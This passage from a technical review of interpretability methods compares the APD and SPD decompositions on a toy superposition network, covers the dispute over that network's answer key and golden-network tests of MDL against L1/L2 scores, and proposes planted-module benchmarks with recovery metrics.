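for each of them. The network has only 50 hidden neurons. It could give each neuron one function and ignore the other 50, but the trained network reaches a lower loss than that by using several neurons for each input. The presumed mechanisms are therefore 100 overlapping computations.

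APD found a component for each input. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The output hardly changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, but changed much more when they removed those too. Some components also contained part of a second input's function, so removing them made the output worse when that second input was active.

The mixing was related to k, the average number of components that APD may use per input example. Each input is active 1% of the time, so k = 1 matches the average of one active input per example. But the number of active inputs in a batch of 256 examples varies around 256. When it is higher, k = 1 allows too few components, and training rewards APD for putting two functions in one. The researchers therefore mostly used k = 1.28, which allows about 328 components per batch and is almost always enough. The higher limit caused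 the opposite problem, with some functions spread over several components. Limiting components to rank one in each layer largely solved both problems.

Splitting the 50 neurons between two layers gave similar results, but more components contained two functions. APD performed poorly on a three-layer version, which has 102 inputs and 51 neurons. SPD worked with one, two and three layers, although its results with two and three depended on the random seed.

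SPD and the earlier APD method decompose half of the one-layer network differently. Both divide the matrix leading into the hidden neurons into 100 pieces, one per input. APD also divided the matrix leading out of them into about 100 pieces, whereas SPD found 50 pieces that always act together and so form a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known beforehand which result to expect. They argue that SPD's is correct because it reproduces the network more cleanly, and they attribute APD's to a poorly chosen k.

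SPD's result also depends on the strength of its penalty on importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty too strong, SPD split the outgoing matrix into roughly one piece per input, much as APD had. They could reject that result because the reconstruction was poor. Without that evidence, choosing the penalty that gives the expected number of pieces would make the test circular.

### A disputed answer key

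In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues dispute that this network computes in superposition and attribute its low loss to a flaw in the task. The argument first appeared in an online post in 2025.

The network represents each input by a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions and reads it out along the same direction. A direct path also carries the inputs past the hidden neurons to the output. Random directions are not exactly at right angles, so this path leaks a little of every input into every output. If E is the matrix of directions, the direct path produces EᵀEx, and the hidden neurons have to supply the rest of the target:

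x + ReLU(x) − EᵀEx = ReLU(x) + (I − EᵀE)x.

The last term mixes the inputs, which the designers did not intend. Each input leaks into 99 other outputs at about 3% of its size, and the squares of those leaks add up to about 0.1, compared with a squared error of 1 for failing to compute ReLU(1) at all. The network can therefore noticeably reduce its error by cancelling leaks, without computing more than 50 ReLU functions.

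Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage grew with the size of the mixing term and vanished when they removed it. The neurons also read mainly from the 50 directions in which the mixing matrix is strongest. A solution built from that matrix alone gave a similar pattern of losses, though it did not fully match the trained network. These results are strong evidence that the low loss does not come from computing 100 functions.

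The same task can produce computation in superposition under a different loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with a loss that raises errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total when squared. Raised to the fourth power, the hundred small errors total only 0.01, so computing every function roughly gives a much lower loss than ignoring half of them. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the resulting network gives each input its own sparse pattern of neurons and decodes these patterns linearly. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained patterns with hand-designed ones, the loss was about 1.1 to 1.2 times the trained network's, which is good support for their account.

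The dispute does not invalidate the decompositions of the original network. Researchers compared the pieces with the network's weights, and SPD's matched closely. But finding 100 pieces in the incoming matrix is weak evidence of how many functions the network computes. The matrix has one column for each of the 100 inputs, and a column matters only when its input is active. When about one input is active at a time, one piece per column is the shortest description of almost any such matrix, even one with random weights. The test shows that the methods can separate 100 overlapping patterns in 50 neurons, which is difficult, but a network that only cancelled leaks could have given the same result.

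The same caution applies to later tests on this network. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the inputs and recovered exactly three mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. This shows that targeted decomposition agrees with full decomposition, but it can't show that either method has found separate computations.

A correct method can also score badly if the answer key is wrong. Anyone who assumed that the outgoing matrix contains 100 mechanisms would have marked APD's answer right and SPD's wrong. Planting a circuit through training reduces this risk, because the builder checks the assumed mechanism by intervention before testing any method on it.

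### Does the right answer have the best score?

A planted answer also lets researchers test the score without running a search. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, hand-built a recurrent network that recognises any run of a's followed by equally many b's. It keeps a running count of the a's minus the b's, so it is correct for every length. They call it a golden network and ask whether it would beat an imperfect network on common training scores.

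For comparison, they trained networks of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings. The network that did best on validation data was correct for up to 72 a's and then began to miscount. The table shows the lowest score they found at or near each network, with the L1 and L2 penalties at their weakest setting.

| Score | Golden network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
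| Prediction loss with L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction loss with L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The two networks have nearly the same prediction loss because long strings are rare. L1 and L2 rank the flawed network well ahead of the golden one, and only MDL ranks the golden one first.

This happens because the two scores penalize individual weights differently. The golden network contains weights of 127, which keep its counter stable. Before scaling, the L2 penalty is 16,129 for such a weight but only 0.11 for a weight of 0.337. The MDL code writes each weight as a fraction, so the code's length depends on the number of digits in the fraction instead of the size of the weight. It uses 19 bits for 127/1 and 41 bits for 337/1000.

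Lan and colleagues also changed all the weights together along two random directions and computed the scores on a 51 by 51 grid. Under MDL the golden network was the best point on the grid, while under L1 and L2 the best point was a network that makes mistakes. The MDL result is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any small random change turns simple fractions into complicated ones. A hand-built network with equally simple weights but the wrong behaviour could also be the best point in its neighbourhood. Comparing the golden network with the trained one is more informative, though careful rounding of the trained network's weights might make its description much shorter.

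Abudy and colleagues ran searches starting from known solutions, or golden networks. These searches test more alternatives than a grid does, and they also covered arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. With L1 or L2 regularization, the final network always did worse on test data than the golden network.

For modules, the equivalent of a golden network is a network with a planted partition. In the example with two layers of 8 units, if the builder plants two modules and the four blocks receive 12, 12, 2 and 2 edges, the correct answer is two modules. But at one bit per unit for the partition, the description length is slightly shorter for a single group. This error comes from the small size of the network rather than a defect in the score. With 16 units in each layer and the same densities, the planted partition takes about 39 fewer bits than a single group. A score that still rejected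 the planted partition in much larger networks with these densities would be defective.

### A comparison on the same networks

None of these studies runs a description-length score, graph clustering and an ablation search on the same planted networks. The circuit benchmarks compare circuit-finding methods with one another, and the toy tasks compare APD with SPD. A direct comparison would need several kinds of test network:

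| Test network | Correct answer | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with separate circuits | Three modules | Missed or merged modules |
| Three tasks whose circuits share components | Three overlapping circuits | Forcing shared components into one module |
| Three tasks separated only along rotated directions | Three sets of directions, but no groups of neurons | Reporting neuron groups that have no separate function |
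| The first network with its weights shuffled within each layer | No modules beyond the layers | Finding modules in random wiring |

InterpBench can't currently fill the first two rows because each of its models has only one circuit. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models with many circuits as a next step, and InterpBench's training procedure could plant them.

A proper code provides some protection against false alarms on networks without modules. If the edges come from the distribution that the code without groups assumes, the chance that any partition shortens the description by d bits or more is at most 2^(−d). This bound holds however many partitions the search tries, because the message includes the bits that name the partition. A saving of 10 bits or more would occur in fewer than one such graph in a thousand, whereas modularity has no such guarantee.

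The guarantee does not extend to trained networks, whose hubs and uneven weights can make the score favor dividing them into groups even when no group has a separate job. Shuffled networks show how often this happens, but they no longer perform any task. It is harder to build a trained network that certainly has no modules, because a network may split up even a task that seems like a single job. To decide whether an odd number of inputs are on, for instance, it could handle the left and right halves of its inputs separately and then combine the results.

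Each method should be run with settings fixed in advance, on networks trained from several random seeds. For every network, the experimenter should record the scores of both the planted answer and the answer the method returned, to distinguish failures of the search from failures of the score. The experimenter should also use interventions to check that each planted module still performs its function after training, since most of the 30 programs in the extended benchmark did not survive training.

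The methods return different kinds of objects, so no single recovery measure suits them all. Precision and recall work for circuits that overlap. For weight components, one-to-one matching would prevent an undivided network from getting a perfect score. For partitions, the adjusted Rand index works well as long as there are modules to find. In the network with two layers of 8 units and two planted modules, exchanging one unit from each module lowers the index from 1 to 0.53. Splitting each module in half gives 0.44, and returning the two layers as the modules gives −0.07.

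On a network with no modules, the index cannot measure how badly a method failed, because every partition other than the correct single group scores 0, whether it has two groups or sixteen. For these networks, the experimenter should report how often the method finds any modules, how many it finds and how many bits they appear to save.
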